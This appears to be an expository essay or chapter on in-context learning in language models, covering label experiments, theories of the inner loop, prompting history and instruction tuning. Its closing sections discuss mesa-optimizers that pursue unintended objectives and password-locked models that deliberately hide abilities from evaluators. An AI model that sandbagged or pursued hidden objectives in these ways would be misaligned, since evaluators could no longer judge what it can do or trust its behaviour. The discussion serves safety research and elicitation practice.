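If demonstrations mostly identify a task, a well-worded instruction should be able to replace them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tried this on French-to-English translation. They used Babbage and Curie, two smaller models from the GPT-3 family that OpenAI offered to outside users. One of their prompts had just the labels "French:" and "English:", and another announced that a masterful French translator "flawlessly translates the phrase". The scores are in BLEU:

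| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language labels | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language labels | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language labels | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With the language labels, ten demonstrations improved Curie's score by 0.1. One demonstration lowered the score, because the model sometimes treated the example as the start of a story and carried its content into the translation. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the main function of few-shot examples is "task location", pointing the model to a task it has already learned.

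As with the German scores, the GPT-3 paper's zero-shot prompts had understated what the models could do. Demonstrations could still help, since the 6.7-billion-parameter model's published score with 64 of them was 36.4, higher than anything in the table. Reynolds and McDonell had to guess the models' sizes, and took Babbage and Curie to have 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, list them at 1.3 and 6.7 billion, which might explain why Reynolds and McDonell couldn't reproduce the GPT-3 paper's one-shot scores. Brown and colleagues had also already accepted that the models must learn translation during pretraining. Reynolds and McDonell themselves thought examples were the best way to communicate some tasks, such as those with an unusual format.

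### Random labels and abstract labels

Pan and colleagues wanted an experiment in which recognising a task and learning one would lead to different answers. They define task recognition as using the inputs and the labels in the demonstrations without using the information about which label goes with which input:

$$p_\theta\big(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^K\big)=p_\theta\big(y\mid x,\{x_i\}_{i=1}^K,\{y_i\}_{i=1}^K\big)$$

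If a model makes the same prediction from K input-label pairs as from the same inputs and labels with the pairing removed, shuffling the labels among the demonstrations makes no difference to the prediction. Task learning means picking up a new link between inputs and labels from the pairs, so shuffling would ruin it.

Take four invented film reviews as demonstrations and a fifth as the test item:

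| Review | True labels | Random labels | Abstract labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, funny film." | positive | negative | 1 |
| "I walked out halfway." | negative | negative | 0 |
| "The best cast of the year." | positive | positive | 1 |
| "Two hours I won't get back." | negative | positive | 0 |
| *Test:* "Dull from start to finish." | *negative* | *negative* | *0* |

The last row gives the answer scored as correct. A model that only recognises tasks would identify sentiment classification from the film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", and would answer "negative" under both true and random labels. With abstract labels it could only guess between 0 and 1. A model that relied only on the pairs would do well with true and abstract labels, but would have to guess with the random labels here, because each label goes with one good review and one bad one.

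Min, Lyu and colleagues had already run the random-label test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, 16 demonstrations per prompt, and six language models from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3. They scored each model with a "direct" method, which compares the probability of each label given the input, and a "channel" method, which compares the probability of the input given each label. Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

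In a smaller set of tests, Min and colleagues gave every demonstration a wrong label. A model that had learned the pairing from these demonstrations should do worse than chance. In three of the four combinations of model and task type, the prompts kept at least 92% of the benefit of correct demonstrations. In the fourth, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on classification, accuracy fell by nearly 10 points but stayed higher than with no demonstrations.

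Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring, but by at most 2 under channel scoring. MetaICL, which was trained explicitly to use demonstrations, was the model least affected by randomly assigned labels, losing less than 1 point. This training seems to have made its scores almost independent of how inputs and labels were paired.

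Min and colleagues could test GPT-3 on only six of the datasets, and most of their evidence comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Pan and colleagues studied what changes with model size. They tested all three kinds of label on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, the smallest with 350 million parameters.

With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with true ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved but didn't match its accuracy with true labels. Accuracy with abstract labels rose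 more slowly on natural language inference, which is harder than judging sentiment.

So Min and colleagues' result holds best for small models and short prompts. The flat random-label curve is weaker evidence that recognition stops improving, because random labels can mislead a model that learns from the pairs. If large models recognise tasks better but are also misled more by random labels, the two effects could cancel out.

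The abstract-label result also shows a fairly modest kind of learning. The model must link the digit 0 to bad reviews, but it could tell bad reviews from good ones before it saw the prompt. Pan and colleagues similarly concede that the model may be mapping the patterns in the demonstrations back to concepts from pretraining, which they say one could consider an advanced form of task recognition.

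### Two theories of the inner loop

On one theory, the model infers which of many known tasks the text is an instance of. If D stands for the demonstrations and t for a possible task, its prediction is an average over tasks, each weighted by how well it fits:

$$p(y\mid D,x)=\sum_t p(y\mid x,t)\;p(t\mid D,x)$$

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that if the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can pick these up efficiently from a prompt, under mild assumptions. They concluded that in this setting in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it, though their starting assumption already puts the tasks into the pretraining text. The other theory holds that a forward pass imitates gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. Start a simple linear predictor with all weights at zero,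 give it one training step of size η on the demonstrations, and its prediction for a new input x is

$$\hat y=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

After one gradient step from zero weights on the demonstrations, a linear model predicts by adding up their answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to the new one. An attention layer computes a similar sum, so a transformer could in principle get the effect of a training step without changing its weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin et al., 2025) similarly treats the context as an implicit weight update.

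The theories converge if the set of possible tasks is large enough to include nearly any rule, because inferring the task then amounts to learning it. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, built a test based on this idea. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language and gave shorter programs more weight. This let them calculate exactly how probable each output was, given some examples of a hidden program's behaviour. They then showed language models the same examples.

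Across 105 configurations, accuracy reached 92% and rose with model size, but larger models' probabilities were no closer to the exact ones. In 45 of the 46 configurations that revealed probabilities, the models' probabilities were further from the exact values than those of a predictor that treats every next symbol as equally likely. As examples accumulated, models lost one task they had solved for every two they gained, compared with one in nine for the exact calculation.

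This is a problem for the idea that models carry out ideal inference over short programs. It is less of a problem for inference in general, because the models were not given the programming language or the weights, and may have started with different prior probabilities for the possible rules.

### Evidence from inside the models and from artificial tasks

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for recognition and learning in a model's attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They gave each head a recognition score for how strongly its output pointed towards the set of candidate labels, and a learning score for how far it favoured the correct label over the others. The heads that scored highly for recognition were largely different from those that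 scored highly for learning. Removing heads and altering the demonstrations also affected recognition and learning separately.

Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, were mostly recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. This suggests that induction heads help a model find the possible answers more than they help it choose between them.

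The word "learning" needs some care, because a few-shot score alone can't show whether the model learned the task from the demonstrations. The model may favour "negative" for a dull film because the demonstrations pair bad reviews with that word, or because it already associated the two from pretraining.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), Niu, Dutta and colleagues studied the Pythia models. Pythia's developers had saved copies of the models at many points in training, which lets researchers compare a model's abilities with the amount of text it had seen. Niu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm, meaning a procedure that works on any symbols, whatever they stand for.

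de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a formal definition. A learner has learned a task if its error stays low even on inputs drawn from a different distribution than its examples. By that standard, in-context learning can count as learning mathematically, and how well it works is a matter for experiment. de Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine artificial tasks, such as checking a route through a maze or deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of zeros. The main results cover 1.89 million predictions per model, with up to 100 demonstrations in a prompt.

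Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, many more than people usually associate with few-shot prompting. With that many, replacing the instruction with random words made little difference. The demonstrations made the instruction largely unnecessary, whereas in Reynolds and McDonell's translation test an instruction had replaced the demonstrations. One would expect this difference if the model already knows French but has to learn an unfamiliar task from its examples.

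The models' accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the demonstrations, most of all when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks of similar formal difficulty, with a best average of 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string and 63% for checking a path through a maze. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

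Older methods such as decision trees beat the language models' average performance on half of the tasks. The comparison is uneven because the older methods were trained on 2,000 examples, while the prompts held at most 100. The language models also date from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter left out models trained to reason at length before answering. He expects those would do better but still have trouble with unfamiliar inputs.

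Artificial tasks leave out most of what people want a model to learn from a prompt. CL-bench, a benchmark by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses long documents that contain new or obscure material, including the laws of an invented country and the manual for a fictional drone system. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on these documents. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so pretraining supplies very few of the answers. A model that solves such a task has learned something from its prompt in the everyday sense. Most of the documents state the rules outright, however, so the learning is more like reading a textbook than working out a rule from examples. In 199 of the tasks, though, the model has to discover patterns in data or work out how a simulated system behaves.

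## How an evaluation setting became the ordinary way to use a model

Brown and colleagues used demonstrations to test GPT-3's abilities. Two weeks after their paper came out, OpenAI began offering the model to outside developers, and demonstrations became a way to instruct it. Some of the paper's first readers hadn't expected demonstrations to be used this way.

### The reception in 2020

Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, recalled "remarkably little interest from researchers" when the paper appeared, and thought they were missing the main result. GPT-3 used an old design and was 117 times larger than GPT-2, yet it could follow directions and pick up tasks from a few examples, although nobody had built these abilities into it. Branwen thought this happened because memorising becomes inefficient once the training text is varied enough. A network can store tens of thousands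 of sums in the space it needs to encode addition as a procedure, but it can't store every sum on the internet, so eventually the most efficient way to predict sums is to add. A model trained on endless small variations on tasks should likewise learn a general procedure for adapting to them. GPT-3's loss had also kept falling with size as earlier scaling laws predicted, so Branwen expected much larger models to gain further abilities.

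That forecast turned out to be right. The explanation is harder to test, and it assumes that GPT-3 really was learning new tasks from its prompts.

nostalgebraist saw a bigger GPT-2 whose makers had spent most of their paper reproducing BERT's results, and took few-shot prompting for a way of showing off the model's properties, since "obviously" nobody would use it in practice. In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism but admitted to not having understood that OpenAI "really meant it". The release of a product built on prompting "blindsided me".

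The machine-learning establishment was more enthusiastic. One referee called the paper seminal and recommended it for the best paper award (NeurIPS, 2020). It was one of three winners, chosen from the 30 submissions with the highest review scores. The award committee called the few-shot performance "a very surprising result" that was likely to withstand the test of time. In a press statement for the conference, Brown and colleagues emphasised that users could get a wide range of tasks done "simply by asking the model in words". They also thought they were "probably approaching the limits of scaling", nearly the opposite of what Branwen had concluded from the same results.

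Public excitement came in July, when OpenAI let more people try the model. An article in MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, quotes a developer who said that playing with GPT-3 "feels like seeing the future". A month later the same magazine published a sceptical test, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in which Marcus and Davis (2020) wrote openings of everyday stories for GPT-3 to continue. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague who had it ran the prompts. In one story, someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court.

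The article shows only failures, but the full set of 157 tests from 2020 had more mixed results. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, using about 80 different prompts.

Marcus and Davis foresaw the reply that GPT-3 might do better with another prompt. They tried one that explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and offered two answers to choose from. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That's a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the answers. But neither prompt is strong evidence about what GPT-3 knew. One right choice between two options could be luck, and a death isn't a very strange continuation of a story about someone who can't smell what they are drinking.

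Another user got different results from questions that Marcus had earlier used against GPT-2. The prompt in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* introduces the physicist Stephen Hawking as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly, even when the questions are silly. With that introduction, GPT-3 answered all the questions well.

### A text box in place of a training run

The OpenAI API, the product that surprised nostalgebraist, opened to selected users on 11 June 2020. Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* that it was the company's first commercial product. An API lets other people's software use a service. With this one, a developer sent text to OpenAI's computers and got back a continuation.

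OpenAI (2020) described its API as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface and told users they could "program" it by showing it a few examples. The announcement also offered fine-tuning on a customer's own data, but early users of the beta generally could not train the model, and it was too large to run at home. If the output was wrong, they could change the sampling settings or rewrite the prompt.

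The few-shot setting was useful beyond benchmarks because a developer could get the same model to translate text or write quizzes within minutes, without collecting a dataset. But small changes in a prompt's wording could alter the result. People began trading prompts and advice about them, and called the skill of writing prompts "prompt programming" and later "prompt engineering".

### Training models to follow instructions

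Demonstrations were especially useful with the original GPT-3 because it often continued the text of a request instead of carrying it out. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, gives the example of asking whether a tweet is positive or negative. In the training text, such a question may have been followed by an elaboration, or by someone denying that it matters, and the model may continue in the same way. In January 2022, OpenAI gave the example of a prompt asking GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 continued the prompt as a list, as it did with demonstrations, and added a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

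Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) improved zero-shot performance with more training. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, they took a language model with 137 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on more than 60 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions in ordinary language, to produce FLAN. To test whether it could follow instructions for unfamiliar tasks, they grouped the datasets by type and left the whole group they were testing out of the fine-tuning. For example, a model tested on whether one sentence follows from another was not fine-tuned on any dataset of that kind. Without demonstrations, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on several it also beat GPT-3 with demonstrations. The two models had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instructions, but FLAN also did much better than the model it started from.

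In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to customers' requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired workers, had workers rank several outputs for the same prompt, and trained a second model to predict these rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 produce outputs that the second model scored highly. The workers preferred the resulting InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when the original's prompt included demonstrations. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

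ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used a similar method with conversations. A plain request to a chatbot is a zero-shot prompt, though most ChatGPT users have probably never heard the term.

The meaning of "zero-shot" changed along the way. In "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", it meant that the model had not been trained on examples of tasks beyond whatever occurred in the pretraining text. An instruction-trained model has also been trained on many requests with good answers, so "zero-shot" now describes the prompt and gives little information about the training. "Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners", the FLAN paper, kept closer to the older sense by leaving tasks related to the test task out of the fine-tuning, but a company that trains on a broad mixture of user requests can rarely promise that.

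The wording of prompts still mattered after instruction training. When Davis and Marcus repeated their tests in 2022 with an instruction-trained GPT-3, the answers were less bizarre, but 40 of the 80 succeeded under strict grading, or 50%, compared with 45% two years earlier. Some answers gave advice, such as asking the waiter for a spoon, instead of continuing the story. Story openings are no longer a natural way to question such a model, so the small gain probably understates the improvement in ordinary use.

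### Worked reasoning in the prompt

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added intermediate steps to the demonstrations in few-shot prompts, which for arithmetic had normally contained only questions and answers. For a question about a baker who has 12 rolls, sells 5 and bakes 8 more, a standard demonstration would give only the answer, 15. A chain-of-thought demonstration would first state that 12 − 5 = 7 and 7 + 8 = 15. The model then writes out its own steps for the next question. Because it predicts each token from all the text so far, it can use those steps to work out the answer.

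With eight demonstrations that included reasoning steps, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 57% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 18% when the demonstrations had only answers. Smaller models gained little or got worse, often writing fluent steps that made no sense. Reynolds and McDonell had already tried prompts that made a model break a problem into parts before answering.

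Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) soon showed that the demonstrations weren't essential. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, they added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then asked for the final answer. These are the percentages that an instruction-trained GPT-3 got right on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems:

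| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight demonstrations with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight demonstrations with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt improved results far more than eight demonstrations without reasoning did, so the model could already produce useful steps and mainly needed prompting to write them. Demonstrations with reasoning still did best. Kojima and colleagues had tried several sentences, and this one worked best, which raises the same question about hidden tuning that Perez and colleagues raised about GPT-3.

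Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer, without being prompted to. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompting consistently lowered the performance of its own reasoning model, and advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. DeepSeek also rewrote some standard few-shot benchmarks as zero-shot ones before testing the model on them.

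DeepSeek's report doesn't establish why this happened. One possible reason is that training used bare problems, so a prompt full of solved ones was unfamiliar. Another is that short worked solutions encouraged the model to reason less.

### Demonstrations and context in present use

Not all the main laboratories reached DeepSeek's conclusion. In a 2025 guide to its reasoning models, OpenAI recommended starting without examples and adding a few if the output had complicated requirements, but warned that examples which don't quite match the instructions can make results worse. Anthropic suggested three to five varied examples and said they could be used with its models' extended reasoning. Google recommended always including examples in prompts for Gemini.

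These guides cover different models and different uses, so they conflict less than they seem to. A demonstration conveys a house style, an unusual table layout or the line between two categories in a company's filing system well, because descriptions of such things tend to be long and still leave gaps. In 2021, demonstrations had likewise helped FLAN most on tasks with complicated outputs. A mathematics problem usually contains everything the model needs, so an example adds less and may distract.

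Test reports still use the GPT-3 paper's labels, with additions. Meta's Llama 3 report gives results for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, both as "5-shot" and as "0-shot, CoT", where CoT stands for chain of thought. The choice of setting can change which model appears to be ahead. In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, using a method that samples 32 chains of thought and looks for agreement among them. With the usual five demonstrations, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. For reasoning models and agents, the number of demonstrations often matters less than how long the model may reason, which tools it has and how many attempts count. Programmers now also use "one-shot" as a verb, meaning to get an app working at the first attempt, usually with no demonstration.

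By 2025, many developers no longer thought of the prompt as a single text that someone writes. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, accumulates search results, files, error messages and notes. "Context engineering" is the work of deciding which of these the model should see at each step. In a September 2025 guide, Anthropic treated demonstrations as one part of this context and recommended a small set of typical examples over a long list of special cases.

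Much of this work no longer needs a person. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code around the model that builds prompts, runs tools and keeps track of progress. It calls the harness "a versatile automatic prompt engineer". When the user types a request, the harness may assemble dozens of prompts that the user never reads.

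### The inner loop as a learned optimizer

AI safety researchers had their own reason to care about in-context learning. A year before GPT-3, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. The paper defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some internal objective. Training only rewards good behaviour on the training data, so a model could acquire an objective that differs from the intended one and pursue it in situations that training never covered.

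GPT-3 looked like a possible step toward learned optimizers, because an outer loop of training had produced an inner loop of adaptation that nobody had designed. In his Alignment Newsletter of 3 June 2020, Rohin Shah took the paper as some evidence that neural networks can learn to reason generally, an assumption behind the worry about learned optimizers. He didn't take it as evidence that GPT-3 was searching for ways to achieve an objective.

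The distinction matters because good performance often requires adaptation. To do well, a network trained to play slot machines whose odds change from game to game has to keep track of which machines have paid out and play those more. This looks like a learning algorithm, but it is also a policy that depends on what the network has observed, just as a Pong-playing network's moves depend on the position of the ball. We can't tell from the behaviour whether the network searches among plans or applies stored rules. Training a model to predict text similarly rewards it for using earlier examples, however it does so internally.

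This objection weakens GPT-3 as evidence for search, but the concern remains. A model that only locates tasks from its pretraining should behave fairly similarly to its training text, while one that can learn new things from its prompt may behave in ways that nobody could have checked beforehand. The difference is a matter of degree, and the experiments on random and abstract labels suggest that larger models learn more from the prompt.

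Later work used the term "mesa-optimizer" more narrowly. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems and called them mesa-optimizers after finding that their forward passes closely matched steps of gradient descent. These models optimize their fit to the examples in the prompt. That is very different from pursuing an objective about the world across prompts, which is what makes Hubinger and colleagues' scenario dangerous.

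### Failed prompts and tests for dangerous abilities

Safety researchers also concluded from GPT-3 that a model's failure on one prompt does not show that it lacks an ability. Branwen wrote in a July 2020 tweet, quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Nearly every time GPT-3 had "failed" for Branwen, a different prompt or setting eventually worked. Even on SuperGLUE's word-sense task, where GPT-3 had stayed at chance, users later found prompts that raised its score above 70%.

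Marcus and Davis had concluded from the same sensitivity that GPT-3 was untrustworthy. Both conclusions can be right because they apply to different uses. Someone who wants medical advice needs the ordinary prompt to work every time, while someone testing whether a model could help build a weapon needs to know whether any prompt would work, since a determined user can try thousands. Even then, one correct sample doesn't prove that the model has an ability, because it may be lucky, as the two-option question about grape juice shows.

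Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation". The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes it part of the safety commitments for the most capable models. Companies that sign agree to use test methods that keep the risk of underestimating a model's ability low, which can include prompt engineering, tools, more computation per answer and fine-tuning. They also agree to match the elicitation effort that people seeking to misuse the model could realistically make. Relying on a low score from a single zero-shot prompt would clearly not meet that standard.

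No list of prompts can be complete, however, and a model might also hold back on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested a way around both problems in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the ability was there even though ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. This suggests that evaluators should try fine-tuning a model, as well as changing the prompt, before concluding that it can't do something. The lock was artificial, though, and a model that had learned to hide an ability in another way might be harder to unlock. The method also works best when testers can write good demonstrations, which gets difficult once a model is better at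 the task than they are.
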